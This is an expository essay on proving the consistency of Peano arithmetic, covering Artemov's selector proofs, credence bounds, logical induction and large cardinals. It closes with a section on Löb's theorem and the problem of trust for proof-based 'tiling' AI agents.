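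No version of the implicit commitment thesis helps people who doubt that PA is consistent. Each version applies only to someone who accepts PA, and Voevodsky's suspicion that PA might be inconsistent was a reason not to accept it without reservation.

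## Whether a theory can prove its own consistency after all

If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), and logicians usually infer that any consistency proof for PA must use something PA lacks. Sergei Artemov of the City University of New York has argued since 2019 that this inference is mistaken. He accepts Gödel's second theorem but denies that Con(PA) is the right way to express PA's consistency, and he offers a proof of consistency that PA can carry out. If he is right, a doubter may not need Gentzen's axiom or any other assumption beyond PA.

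### Consistency as a series of claims

Hilbert asked for a procedure that works on any given derivation, together with a proof that the procedure always succeeds. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, concludes that we should read consistency as a series of claims

C(0), C(1), C(2), …

where C(n) says that n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1 in PA. Con(PA) packs them all into one sentence, "for every x, C(x)".

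What would it take to prove such a series in PA? In the 2019 debate on the foundations of mathematics mailing list, Artemov wrote that a scheme is provable if each of its instances is. Chow (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, replied with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If anyone ever proves it, by whatever means, then each instance has an elementary proof by calculation, and the conjecture would count as elementary too. Artemov's published definition avoids this by asking for two things, which together make up a selector proof:

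- a selector, which is a procedure s that takes any n and writes out a PA derivation of the nth claim;
- a verifier, which is a single PA derivation showing that s always does this.

For consistency, the verifier proves

∀x Prf(s(x), ⌜C(x)⌝)

Artemov points out that mathematicians accept such proofs all the time. Complete induction is the principle that if each number has a property whenever all smaller numbers do, then every number has it. No single sentence of PA expresses this for every formula. The textbook proof shows how to derive it for any given formula, and mathematicians readily say that PA proves complete induction.

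Artemov also uses the theory T_ω from Turing's progressions, which starts with PA and adds Con(T₀), Con(T₁) and so on. In 2021 Moshe Vardi asked him what was wrong with this argument. Any derivation in T_ω uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some Tₙ. But Con(Tₙ) is an axiom of T_ω, so the derivation doesn't end in a contradiction. Artemov answered that nothing is wrong with it. It is a selector proof in T_ω of T_ω's consistency, even though T_ω does not prove Con(T_ω).

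Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, argues that Con(PA) is stronger than the claim that PA is consistent. Some structures satisfy all of PA's axioms but contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number 0, 1, 2, …. The "for every x" in Con(PA) covers these elements too. In a structure where Con(PA) is false, the supposed derivation of 0 = 1 can be one of these extra elements, in which case it doesn't correspond to any finite list of formulas.

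Such structures exist if PA is consistent, and they explain why PA can't prove Con(PA). But they don't show that Con(PA) states more than the consistency of PA. On its ordinary reading, x ranges over the natural numbers, and the sentence means exactly that no derivation in PA ends in 0 = 1. When PA proves that addition is commutative, the variables can range over the extra elements too, and nobody thinks that "for every x and y, x + y = y + x" overstates the commutative law.

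### The construction

PA can't state the soundness argument for its own consistency, because it can't define truth for all its sentences. But for any fixed n, it can define a partial truth predicate, Tr_n, for formulas with at most n alternating quantifiers. For each such formula A, PA proves that Tr_n holds of A if and only if A, and a computer can write out the derivation.

Given a derivation D in PA, Artemov's selector does the following:

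1. It finds an n large enough for every formula in D.
2. For each axiom A that D uses, it derives A, which takes one line, and then derives that A is true according to Tr_n.
3. It derives that the rules used in D lead from formulas that are true in this sense to others that are.
4. It works through D and derives that every line is true in this sense.
5. It derives that 0 = 1 is not, and concludes that D does not end in 0 = 1.

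The result is a PA derivation of C(D). Gadsby (2025) notes in *Properties of Selector Proofs* that the recipe is mechanical enough for elementary arithmetic to prove that it always works. But the selector's derivations need more of PA's induction as n grows.

Most of the mathematics here is old. Logicians have long known that PA proves the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms, and every derivation uses only finitely many axioms. In *Forward*, Chow (2019) mentions a similar fact about ZF and says he saw no new philosophical insight. Artemov adds that PA can verify the whole family of proofs at once. In *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Grobner (2026) extends the method to ZF and many other theories. His selector collects the axioms that a derivation D uses, proves in the theory that this finite set is consistent, and derives from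 this that D does not end in a contradiction.

### The empty selector

The main difficulty is that a much simpler selector also meets the definition. Given n, it checks whether n codes a derivation of 0 = 1.

- If n doesn't, the selector writes out the calculation that shows this.
- If n does, the selector copies the derivation of 0 = 1 and adds a few steps from 0 = 1 to C(n), since a contradiction implies everything.

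Either way, the output is a PA derivation of C(n), and PA can easily prove that this holds for every n. But the procedure does not exclude the second case. Heck (2019) shows in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* that, for every theory T containing basic arithmetic, a weak part of PA can prove "for every n, T proves that n codes no derivation of 0 = 1". This holds even when T is PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom.

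The verifier's conclusion is therefore true whether or not PA is consistent, so learning that it is true gives nobody a reason to believe that PA is consistent. A theorem in Gadsby's paper makes this more exact. Let F be a property that computation can check. Then PA has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2), … exactly if

PA ⊢ Con(PA) → ∀x F(x)

In one direction, suppose PA proves that it proves every F(n). If some F(n) were false, PA would also refute it by calculation and so be inconsistent. In the other direction, the selector tests F(n) and, if it is true, writes out the calculation. If F(n) is false, PA must be inconsistent, so the selector searches for a contradiction and derives F(n) from it.

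If F(n) is C(n), the condition becomes Con(PA) → Con(PA). Every sentence implies itself, so PA has a selector proof of its own consistency. More generally, PA has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when it has a conditional consistency proof that starts from PA, meaning a proof of Con(PA) → Con(W). Gadsby credits this result to Aleksandar Ignjatović.

### Artemov's reply

Artemov describes the empty selector himself and rejects it. He says that a consistency proof starts with an informal argument, which treats PA's axioms as meaningful statements and shows that no derivation ends in a contradiction. Formalizing the argument in PA then confirms that it used no principle from outside PA. The empty selector comes with no such argument, because if a derivation did end in a contradiction, the selector would produce only what he calls a "fake proof". When Heck raised the objection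 on the mailing list, Artemov replied that he had never proposed the notion Heck was criticizing. Heck answered that Artemov's own proof was just an informal version of the same statement.

Artemov (2026) adds in *Provability of Consistency* that everyone relies on informal judgement here. We say that Con(PA) expresses consistency, and dismiss artificial sentences that PA does prove, because of what these sentences mean. This is a fair point, but once we agree on what Con(PA) means, a proof of it establishes something that would be false if PA were inconsistent. The formal theorem in a selector proof would be true even if PA were inconsistent, so all the evidence for consistency has to come from the informal argument.

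The form of Artemov's construction doesn't separate good theories from bad ones either. If we add 0 = 1 to PA as an axiom, that axiom alone is a one-line derivation D. Given D, the selector derives at step 2 that 0 = 1 is true according to Tr_n, because it is an axiom. At step 5, it derives that 0 = 1 is not true according to Tr_n and concludes that D does not end in 0 = 1. Each step is a correct derivation in the new theory. Grobner's stricter definition doesn't exclude this, because his theorem covers every extension of PA whose axioms an algorithm can recognise, whether or not the extension is consistent. Similarly, the theory U, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent, has a selector proof of its own consistency and also proves outright that it is inconsistent.

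Unlike these theories, PA has axioms we believe. Artemov in effect agrees that this matters, since he says that the informal stage fails for an inconsistent theory. That stage is the soundness argument from true axioms, applied to one level of complexity at a time. It improves on the usual version because it doesn't need a general notion of truth, but it doesn't help someone who doubts one of the axioms in D, because step 2 uses that axiom. Anyone who has D can also check whether it ends in 0 = 1 by reading its last line.

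In the 2019 debate, Anton Freund (2019, *Provability of Consistency*) asked what we gain by establishing that PA is consistent in Artemov's sense. Consistency in the usual sense guarantees that PA's universal checkable theorems are true, and Artemov now claims the same benefit for his version. If one of these theorems had a false instance, PA would have a derivation of 0 = 1, with some code k, and he says that the selector proof rules this out. But the selector supplies only another PA derivation, ending in the statement that k codes no derivation of 0 = 1. If PA were inconsistent, that statement would be false, so we can rely on it only if we already trust PA about checkable statements.

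### How far the method reaches

Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). Gadsby's theorem explains why. Such a proof would mean that PA proves

Con(PA) → Con(PA + Con(PA))

but PA can't prove this conditional if PA + Con(PA) is consistent, as the comparison of consistency strengths showed.

The method does work for some theories slightly stronger than PA. One of them adds slow consistency, the statement that the part of PA with induction for formulas of complexity n is consistent for every n at which the very fast-growing function f_ε0 has a value. PA can't prove that f_ε0 always has a value, so over PA slow consistency is weaker than Con(PA), but PA still can't prove slow consistency. Freund and Fedor Pakhomov used a selector to prove the useful, ordinary conditional result that adding slow consistency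 to PA creates no contradiction if PA is consistent.

Gödel's theorem still rules out any selector proof of PA's consistency whose derivations all stay within one finite set W of PA's axioms. PA proves reflection for each such set, so if it proved that W proves C(n) for every n, it would also prove that C(n) holds for every n. That statement is Con(PA), which PA cannot prove if it is consistent. Artemov calls such selector proofs compact, and he now takes Gödel's theorem to rule out only compact proofs.

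Gadsby lists other series that PA can prove in this way. One is that induction holds up to each ordinal below ε0, so by Artemov's standard PA proves Gentzen's extra axiom as well. Another is that the program for f_ε0 halts on each input. Yet PA has no selector proof that a program which applies f_ε0 twice halts on each input, even though f_ε0(f_ε0(n)) must have a value if f_ε0 always does. So we can't use the conclusion of a selector proof as a lemma the way we use an ordinary general theorem.

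P. G. Santos, Wilfried Sieg and Reinhard Kahle published a related approach in 2024, which Artemov regards as complementary to his own. They too treat consistency as a claim about each numeral, but they work in a weak part of PA and choose special descriptions of a theory's axioms. They show that if a theory T is consistent, then some such description lets the weak theory prove, for every n, that there is a proof that n doesn't code a contradiction in T. Because the result assumes that T is consistent, it can't be a reason to believe that T is consistent.

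### Changing what counts as a proof

Older ways around Gödel's theorem keep the single sentence but change the notion of provability in it. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 device counts a derivation of A only if no derivation with a smaller code proves the negation of A. PA can prove that no derivation of 0 = 1 counts. Since PA has a derivation of ¬ 0 = 1 with some code k, only a derivation of 0 = 1 with a code below k could count, and a calculation in PA rules out all of those. Heck points out that this also works for many inconsistent theories, because the first derivation of ¬ 0 = 1 only has to come before the first derivation of 0 = 1.

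Solomon Feferman's 1960 version changes the description of the axioms. The new description takes PA's axioms in order and includes each one only if it is consistent with all those before it. If PA is consistent, every axiom is included, so the description picks out exactly the axioms of PA. PA proves that the included axioms are consistent together, because any derivation uses finitely many of them, and the last of these is included only if it is consistent with all the axioms before it. But if PA were inconsistent, the description would leave out the axioms that made it so, and the consistency sentence would still be true.

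Neither construction meets the condition that the formula for provability behave like provability. Grobner contrasts them with Artemov's approach, which keeps the standard notion of a derivation and changes the form of the consistency claim. All three have the same defect for someone who doubts PA's consistency, because the statement PA proves in each case could be true even if PA were inconsistent.

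### Willard's self-verifying theories

Dan Willard's theories avoid this defect by being much weaker than PA. They have subtraction and division as basic operations, and they can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Gödel's argument requires a theory to prove that the codes of derivations can be combined into much larger codes, and these theories can't prove that the larger numbers exist.

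Each theory includes, as an axiom, the statement that no contradiction follows from its axioms, including this one. In theories that prove any two numbers have a sum, the axiom covers only derivations without cuts. In theories that can't prove this, it can cover ordinary derivations. The axiom is a real statement of consistency and would be false if the theory were inconsistent.

We can add an axiom of this kind to PA too. The resulting theory proves its own consistency and contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply, so it is inconsistent. Such an axiom is therefore true for Willard's theories but false for this one, and we can't tell from the axiom alone whether a theory is consistent. We know that Willard's theories are consistent because he proves it in ordinary mathematics, outside the theories.

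### What self-endorsement is worth

Popescu (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, reproduces an exchange in which Artemov says that his approach can increase a doubter's trust in the consistency of PA, because a small part of PA is enough to prove the consistency of all of it. Till Mossakowski answers that finitary methods can't increase that trust. Artemov's claim conflates two parts of the selector proof. A small part of PA is enough to verify that PA proves each C(n). But the derivations of the C(n) use the rest of PA, and someone who trusts only the small part has no reason to believe what the rest proves.

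A selector proof can still be useful to someone who already accepts PA's axioms. Using only principles they accept, they can explain why any given derivation does not end in a contradiction. To conclude that no derivation does, they must also infer "this is so in every case" from "I can show this in each case". Tait's finitist refuses to make that inference, and most arguments for implicit commitment depend on it. Artemov has shown that all the reasoning before it can be carried out in PA. He sees this as a vindication of Hilbert, though he concedes that proving ZF consistent in PA remains out of reach. But Hilbert wanted to secure doubtful mathematics by safer means, and a proof that uses all of PA's induction does not do that for PA.

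Artemov also claims that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying automated provers and AI. He says a system could carry a single finite certificate of its own consistency, which people could check by hand or with an independent program. But a system that reasons in an inconsistent extension of PA could produce an equally correct certificate, so checking it would not show which kind of system they had. A system that wants to rely on whatever it may prove in future also needs the general step that selector proofs leave out, and Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's, prevents it from proving that step for itself. Artemov has a better case against the argument of J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose that human minds surpass machines because a consistent machine cannot prove its own consistency. Nobody has shown that people can establish their own consistency either, and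 his result does show that a program can verify in PA that it will find a PA proof of C(n) for every n. However, this does not remove the barrier that matters for trusting the program's conclusions.

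## How far a consistency proof should raise confidence

A doubter who can't prove Con(PA) in PA has to prove it in some other theory, which could itself be inconsistent. We can describe how much such a proof should raise their confidence using credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in Con(PA) thinks there is a 1% chance that PA is inconsistent.

If A implies B, a coherent person gives B at least as much credence as A. An outright proof of Con(T) in S also yields a conditional proof, in PRA, that T is consistent if S is. Either kind of proof therefore gives the bound

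Pr(Con(T)) ≥ Pr(Con(S))

The right-hand side is the credence that S is consistent, which can be higher than the credence that its axioms are true. The bound assumes that the reader is certain of the conditional. If they give it only a credence of r, perhaps because the proof is long, they get

Pr(Con(T)) ≥ Pr(Con(S)) − (1 − r)

With 0.995 for S and 0.999 for the conditional, Con(T) gets at least 0.994.

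### Working with the bound

The credences in these cases are made up to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose S contains T, as ZFC contains PA. Any contradiction in T is also a contradiction in S, so a person with coherent credences is at least as confident in Con(T) as in Con(S), even before seeing a proof of Con(T) in S. If they assign 0.98 to Con(ZFC) and 0.995 to Con(PA), the proof of Con(PA) in ZFC gives them no reason to change either number.

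Gentzen's metatheory doesn't contain PA, so his proof can change a reader's confidence. Suppose a reader in 1935 had confidence 0.995 in the metatheory (S) and 0.99 in PA (T). Given the proof, these numbers violate the bound. The reader can raise confidence in T to 0.995, lower confidence in S to 0.99, or settle on a value in between for both, and the theorem alone doesn't determine which. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) models mathematical belief as a network in which information flows both ways along an implication, so confidence in S supports T and doubts about T count against S.

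The reader could decide by asking how likely they had thought it that S was consistent and T wasn't. If they had considered the two questions independent, that probability was 0.995 × 0.01, or just under 1%. The proof rules out that possibility. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 raises confidence in T's consistency to about 0.99995 and lowers confidence in S's only from 0.995 to about 0.99495. Without independence, confidence in T's consistency may rise much less, but it still ends up at about 0.995 or higher, and confidence in S's hardly changes.

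This calculation assumes that the reader learns only the conditional. They may also learn that S is stronger than they thought, which can justify trusting it less. For example, Carneiro proved Con(ZF) in Lean's type theory without choice. Anyone who had trusted that type theory because they expected it to be much weaker than ZF lost that reason, and should probably lower their credence in the type theory before raising their credence in ZF.

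A recent result about Quine's set theory NF illustrates the bound with theories that people trust unequally. NFU is a variant of NF that allows objects which have no members and are not sets. In November 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a report from the Busy Beaver wiki that NF has the same interpretability strength as NFU with an axiom of infinity, so each can be translated into the other. GPT-6 Astra found the idea for the argument, and Claude Fable 5.2 turned it into a proof that Lean checked. A contradiction in either theory would give one in the other, so a coherent person must be equally confident that both are consistent. NFU with infinity is equiconsistent with a simple theory of types, and anyone who trusted it more than NF has a good reason to become more confident in NF.

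Suppose two theories, S₁ and S₂, each prove Con(T), and a reader gives each a 0.9 probability of being consistent. T can be inconsistent only if S₁ and S₂ both are. If their consistency is independent, the chance that both are inconsistent is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the probability of Con(T) is at least 0.99. If each is inconsistent exactly when the other is, the lower bound is 0.9 and the second proof adds nothing. If S₂ has a 50% chance of being inconsistent when S₁ is, the lower bound is 0.95.

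Independence is a natural guess when we know nothing about how two statements are related. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defends this guess as a default that later information can overturn, and gives an example where it fails completely. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent, we predict with probability 1 that both are true for infinitely many x. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so both are true only for x = 2.

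The two proofs of Con(T) are information of this kind. If T is inconsistent, S₁ and S₂ both are, so a reader who gives T a 5% chance of being inconsistent must give at least a 5% chance to both S₁ and S₂ being inconsistent, and can't also accept the 1% that independence implies. The reader has to give up either independence or most of their doubt about T, and the proofs again don't determine which.

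### Towers of theories

Suppose T₁ proves Con(T₀), T₂ proves Con(T₁), and so on up to T₁₀. Applying the bound at each level gives

Pr(Con(T₀)) ≥ Pr(Con(T₁)) ≥ … ≥ Pr(Con(T₁₀))

If T₁₀ is consistent, so is every theory below it. The credence that all eleven are consistent therefore equals the credence in Con(T₁₀). We don't multiply eleven separate risks, as we might for a chain of learned systems that can fail independently. Adding levels below T₁₀ doesn't raise the guarantee, though. If a reader gives Con(T₁₀) a credence of 0.8 and has no other evidence, the tower guarantees only 0.8 for Con(T₀), the same as a two-level tower with that credence at the top. Extra levels can even lower the guarantee, because the proofs may contain mistakes. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of error in each of the ten proofs, it drops to 0.79.

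Set theory has a tower of this kind. An inaccessible cardinal yields Con(ZFC), and *A free two-generated left distributive algebra of elementary embeddings* (2025) reports that stronger large cardinal axioms generally yield the consistency of ZFC together with weaker ones. Moving to a higher level doesn't help anyone who doubts ZFC, because every level contains ZFC.

Cheng argues that requiring every metatheory to have its own certificate leads to a regress that no finite agent could complete. Confidence in the theory at the top must therefore come from something other than another consistency proof.

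A contradiction in a stronger theory doesn't show that the weaker theories it extends are inconsistent. Kunen's proof that Reinhardt's axiom is inconsistent with ZFC removed one possible source of support for ZFC, but it gave no new reason to think ZFC itself inconsistent.

### Credence in unproved mathematics

The bound comes from ordinary probability theory, which can't describe how people learn from proofs. "If S is consistent, so is T" was already a theorem before anyone proved it, so a perfectly coherent person's credences would have satisfied the bound all along, and that person would have learned nothing from Gentzen's proof. The reader with credences of 0.995 and 0.99 was incoherent from the start.

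*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every theorem does. A perfectly coherent person must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated it. I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed applying the rule only to implications that someone has already proved, but this doesn't determine how confident to be before there is a proof.

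The probability of a consistency statement depends heavily on which theory supplies the proofs. If the theorems of PA get probability 1, so does Con(PRA), but Con(PA) can have a lower probability. If the theorems of ZFC get probability 1, Con(PA) does too, and the probabilities cannot represent doubts like Voevodsky's about the consistency of PA.

Garrabrant and colleagues replaced perfect coherence with a standard that a computer can meet. They treat each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and every day the system sets a price for each sentence, which serves as its credence. Traders may use any strategy that an efficient program can compute. The system is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. The paper gives an algorithm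 for a logical inductor, which uses a fixed-point theorem to find each day's prices.

Suppose a share of Con(S) trades at 99.5 cents and a share of Con(T) at 99 cents when someone proves that Con(S) implies Con(T). A trader can sell a share of Con(S), buy a share of Con(T), and keep the half-cent difference. If S is consistent, then so is T, and the two payments cancel. If S is inconsistent, the trader owes nothing and may still collect a dollar on T. The trade makes a profit without risk, and prices that allowed it forever would not satisfy the criterion, so the prices must obey the bound in the limit.

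The paper also proves several results about consistency:

- Let T be any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, and let f be any computable function. The price on day n of "T has no derivation of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1. A logical inductor that sees only theorems of PA can thus come to trust ZFC for proofs of any given length, if ZFC is consistent.
- If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, one a day, then the price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" also approaches 1, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

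A program that treats every theory as consistent until somebody finds a contradiction would also satisfy the first result. It would fail the second because it would keep accepting inconsistent theories until somebody found their contradictions.

The price of the full sentence Con(PA), which covers derivations of every length, does not approach 1. A trader could bet on its negation by spending 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it drops below 25, and so on. If the price sank to 0, the trader could collect an unlimited number of shares for a dollar. If PA is consistent, it never refutes the negation, so it never rules out that all those shares will pay, and the trader would count as exploiting the market. The price of the negation must therefore stay above 0 in the limit, which keeps the price of Con(PA) below 1.

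By the same argument, the price of Con(PA) stays above 0 if PA doesn't refute Con(PA). Cheng points out that PA's consistency doesn't rule out such a refutation, but its 1-consistency does.

This leftover uncertainty is a poor measure of how worried anyone should be. It exists because PA has models with elements beyond the ordinary numbers, but a doubter wants to know about actual derivations.

The results also apply to Gentzen's proof, which uses induction up to ε0 to prove Con(PA). Assuming PA is sound, a logical inductor's limiting probability for Con(PA) is strictly higher than its limiting probability for the induction principle. This is because PA with Con(PA) doesn't prove the induction principle, so the inductor keeps a positive probability that Con(PA) holds and the principle fails. If we condition on the induction principle, the result is again a logical inductor, and its probability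 for Con(PA) approaches 1. How much the proof supports Con(PA) therefore depends on the probability of the induction principle, which the logical induction criterion doesn't fix.

In the long run, a logical inductor's prices also agree with its expectations of its later prices. If it predicts that a future proof will raise its price for a sentence, it raises the price now. Similarly, if it learns that its later price for a sentence will be above 0.95, its present price becomes at least about 0.95.

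*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains one restriction on this self-trust. Consider the sentence "my later price for this sentence will be below 0.5". Anyone who knows that the later price will be exactly 0.5 knows that the sentence is false, and so can do better than the later price. The theorem therefore lets present prices use only approximate information about later ones. This self-trust is useful for learning, but it isn't a consistency proof.

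None of this gives a credence for Con(PA) that anyone could use today. The guarantees concern the long run, so a logical inductor would still be one if we set all its prices to 0 on the 23rd day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "ultimately impractical". *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to assign credences to unproved statements.

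### Intended models and track records

If consistency proofs always leave the top theory unsupported, any support for it must come from elsewhere. Waxman observes that it isn't obvious we have rational grounds for believing that PA and ZFC are consistent, let alone for believing this as firmly as we do.

Many people would point to an intended model as their reason for believing a theory consistent. They think they can picture the natural numbers, or the stages of the universe of sets, and see that the axioms are true there. Levy quotes Michael Dummett's remark that most people believe ZF consistent because they suppose they have such a model in mind, however hazily. Dummett was criticizing Hartry Field, who believed ZF consistent but denied that mathematical objects exist. Someone in Field's position can't appeal to the picture. Even for those who can, naive set theory also seemed to have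 an intended model, so a clear-looking picture can justify high confidence but hardly certainty.

People also point out that nobody has found a contradiction. How strongly this supports consistency depends on how likely someone would have been to find a contradiction if there were one. Suppose a person starts with a 10% credence that a theory is inconsistent. If decades of work would have had a 90% chance of uncovering a contradiction, finding none lowers that credence to about 1%. If the chance was only 10%, the credence falls to about 9%.

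Fermat's last theorem, an example Levy takes from Joel David Hamkins, shows the risk of assuming the higher figure. Before Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, someone could have added its negation to the usual axioms. The resulting theory would have been inconsistent, even though many clever people had tried and failed to refute the negation.

A blind search for contradictions would tell us very little. theHigherGeometer (2026) posted a link to a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with 230 states that halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. We could run it for years without learning much, since even a five-state machine can take 47,176,870 steps to halt. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove any specific upper limit on how long 230-state machines run before halting. If it could, it could also prove that this machine runs past the limit and therefore never halts. That would prove Con(ZFC),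 contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Mathematicians have searched for contradictions in a better way, by using the axioms for difficult work and following up their strangest consequences. Russell found his paradox by considering a set that nobody had needed for ordinary mathematics. Kunen refuted Reinhardt's axiom within a few years of its proposal. These cases suggest that experts can quickly find contradictions that lie near a theory's main ideas. But we know only about the contradictions people have found, so we can't tell from the record how many theories have contradictions whose proofs are too long or obscure to find.

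### Agreement between theories and large cardinals

Different theories can also support one another when people arrive at them for different reasons. One sign of such agreement is that the theories mathematicians actually use seem to fall into a single order of strength. Cheng also reports Peter Koellner's case for certain axioms of determinacy, which say that one player has a winning strategy in each of a large class of infinite games. Koellner cites the axioms' many connections with large cardinals and other parts of set theory as reasons to think they are true.

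If two theories are equiconsistent, a contradiction in either would show that the other is inconsistent too, so work on either that turns up no contradiction is some evidence that both are consistent. *Compactness beyond choice and HOD* (2026) mentions an example, Farmer Schlutzenberg's proof that a theory without the axiom of choice is equiconsistent with ZFC plus I0, one of the strongest large cardinal axioms that set theorists study alongside choice.

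But this also means the two theories cannot serve as independent evidence for Con(T). They fail in exactly the same circumstances, so if each proved Con(T) and a reader gave each a probability of 0.9, the lower bound on Con(T) would be 0.9, not the 0.99 that independence would give.

Experts underestimated the strength of Lean's type theory, but they can also overestimate how strong an assumption a result needs. They expected that the failure of the combinatorial principle square at every uncountable cardinal would need the strength of a supercompact cardinal, which is very high in the hierarchy. *The failure of square at all uncountable cardinals* (2026) shows that a much weaker assumption is enough.

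Cheng compares theories using a maxim associated with John Steel: other things being equal, the theory with greater interpretability strength is preferable. This is a reason to adopt large cardinal axioms, since they let us prove more, but no evidence that they are consistent. By the credence bound, ZFC with a large cardinal axiom can't be more likely to be consistent than ZFC alone, and someone who follows the maxim accepts a greater risk of inconsistency in exchange for more theorems.

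Hugh Woodin's work shows that the consistency of the strongest large cardinal axioms is still an open question. More than thirty years ago he introduced the choiceless large cardinals, whose axioms imply the existence of a kind of map that Kunen had ruled out using the axiom of choice. According to *Compactness beyond choice and HOD*, Woodin wanted to explore axioms that might be inconsistent even with ZF. McCallum (2026), in *Inconsistency of Reinhardt cardinals with ZF*, describes two possible futures that Woodin later sketched with Joan Bagaria and Koellner: mathematicians either confirm conjectures that imply the choiceless axioms are inconsistent, or become more confident that the axioms are consistent.

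Woodin's HOD conjecture connects the two futures to the credence bound. The conjecture is about how closely the sets definable from ordinals resemble the whole universe when there are very large cardinals. *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals* (2026) explains that the conjecture is false if certain choiceless axioms are consistent with ZF. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in the conjecture can therefore have a credence of at most 0.3 that those axioms are consistent with ZF. Evidence for the conjecture thus lowers the credence in their consistency, even if nobody has found a contradiction.

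McCallum offers a proof that almost all of the choiceless hierarchy is inconsistent with ZF. Set theorists don't seem to have accepted it, since *Compactness beyond choice and HOD* stated eight months later that no inconsistency had arisen. If correct, the proof would still not refute the part of the hierarchy that Schlutzenberg showed equiconsistent with ZFC plus I0.

Levy, who accepts only proof and intuition as grounds for mathematical belief, rejects this way of weighing evidence. Computers have verified Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10^18, but he thinks we should still doubt it for the next even number. He also denies that we should become gradually less confident as theories get stronger. In his view, calling the 73rd power set of the natural numbers less credible than the second is statistical thinking, which makes sense only to people who accept inductive evidence.

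But his argument is about belief, and someone can decline to believe Con(ZFC) while giving it a credence of 0.99. He also sets aside the fact that mathematicians rely on inductive evidence when they trust a proof checked by a computer or another person. A sceptic who refused all such evidence would have to work through Gentzen's proof alone, and could not treat never having made a mistake before as a reason to trust their own work.

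## Trust between agents that act on proofs

A sceptic who accepts only proofs resembles a hypothetical machine M studied in research on artificial intelligence. M reasons in a theory T, which contains PA and some axioms about M's surroundings. Its designers let it take an action only after it has proved in T that the action is safe. M has no credences and can't appeal to a track record, so before relying on another machine, or on a later version of itself, it must prove that doing so is safe.

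Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such machines in a 2013 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, calls them "tiling" agents because each one approves the construction of another very similar to it, and the pattern repeats. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff hoped to understand how an AI could rewrite itself many times and keep its goals. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a second paper on the subject, in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about successors more intelligent than itself. Both papers had to deal with Löb's theorem, published in 1955.

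### Löb's theorem

One might expect a theory T to prove "if T proves A, then A" for every sentence A, since this only expresses confidence in T. Martin Löb showed that a consistent T can't do this:

If T proves Prov(A) → A, then T proves A.

The sentence Prov(A) → A says that if T proves A, then A is true. T proves this sentence only if T also proves A. The theorem needs the same conditions on Prov as Gödel's second theorem. For the proof, suppose T proves Prov(A) → A. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (Prov(L) → A).

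1. T proves L → (Prov(L) → A), so it also proves that Prov(L) implies Prov(Prov(L) → A).
2. It follows in T that Prov(L) and Prov(Prov(L)) together imply Prov(A).
3. T proves that Prov(L) implies Prov(Prov(L)), so Prov(L) alone implies Prov(A).
4. By our supposition, Prov(A) implies A. So T proves Prov(L) → A.
5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also Prov(L).
6. From lines 4 and 5, T proves A.

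If A is 0 = 1, this is Gödel's second theorem.

### Four cases in which M cannot act

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes four situations in which M should be able to act but can't. Most of them come from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

**Naturalistic trust.** M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory T that M uses. The assistant reports that it has proved A, the sentence M needs before it may act. M now knows Prov(A), but to infer A it needs Prov(A) → A, and by Löb's theorem T proves that only if T proves A. M would have to prove A itself or check every line of the assistant's derivation. M can always check each conclusion before accepting it (output checking), but Löb's theorem prevents M from accepting in advance whatever the assistant will prove (blanket endorsement).

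M has a short proof that a certain program would eventually print a derivation of A, but the derivation is too long for any computer to write down. M knows that it could prove A in principle, but it still may not act.

The designers can fix both problems by adding a rule that whenever A is enough to permit an action, Prov(A) is enough too. They adopt this rule because they trust T, since M doesn't prove that it is safe.

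**Reflectively coherent trust.** M needs "for every n, A(n)" and has proved that, for every n, T proves A(n). The new rule doesn't apply, because it requires a proof that T proves the general statement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a better theory could always go from "for every n, T proves A(n)" to "for every n, A(n)", where T is the theory itself. No consistent theory containing PA can do this. The empty selector from the debate over Artemov's proof shows why. T can prove that, for every n, it proves that n doesn't code a contradiction in T. If T could always take the further step, it would prove its own consistency.

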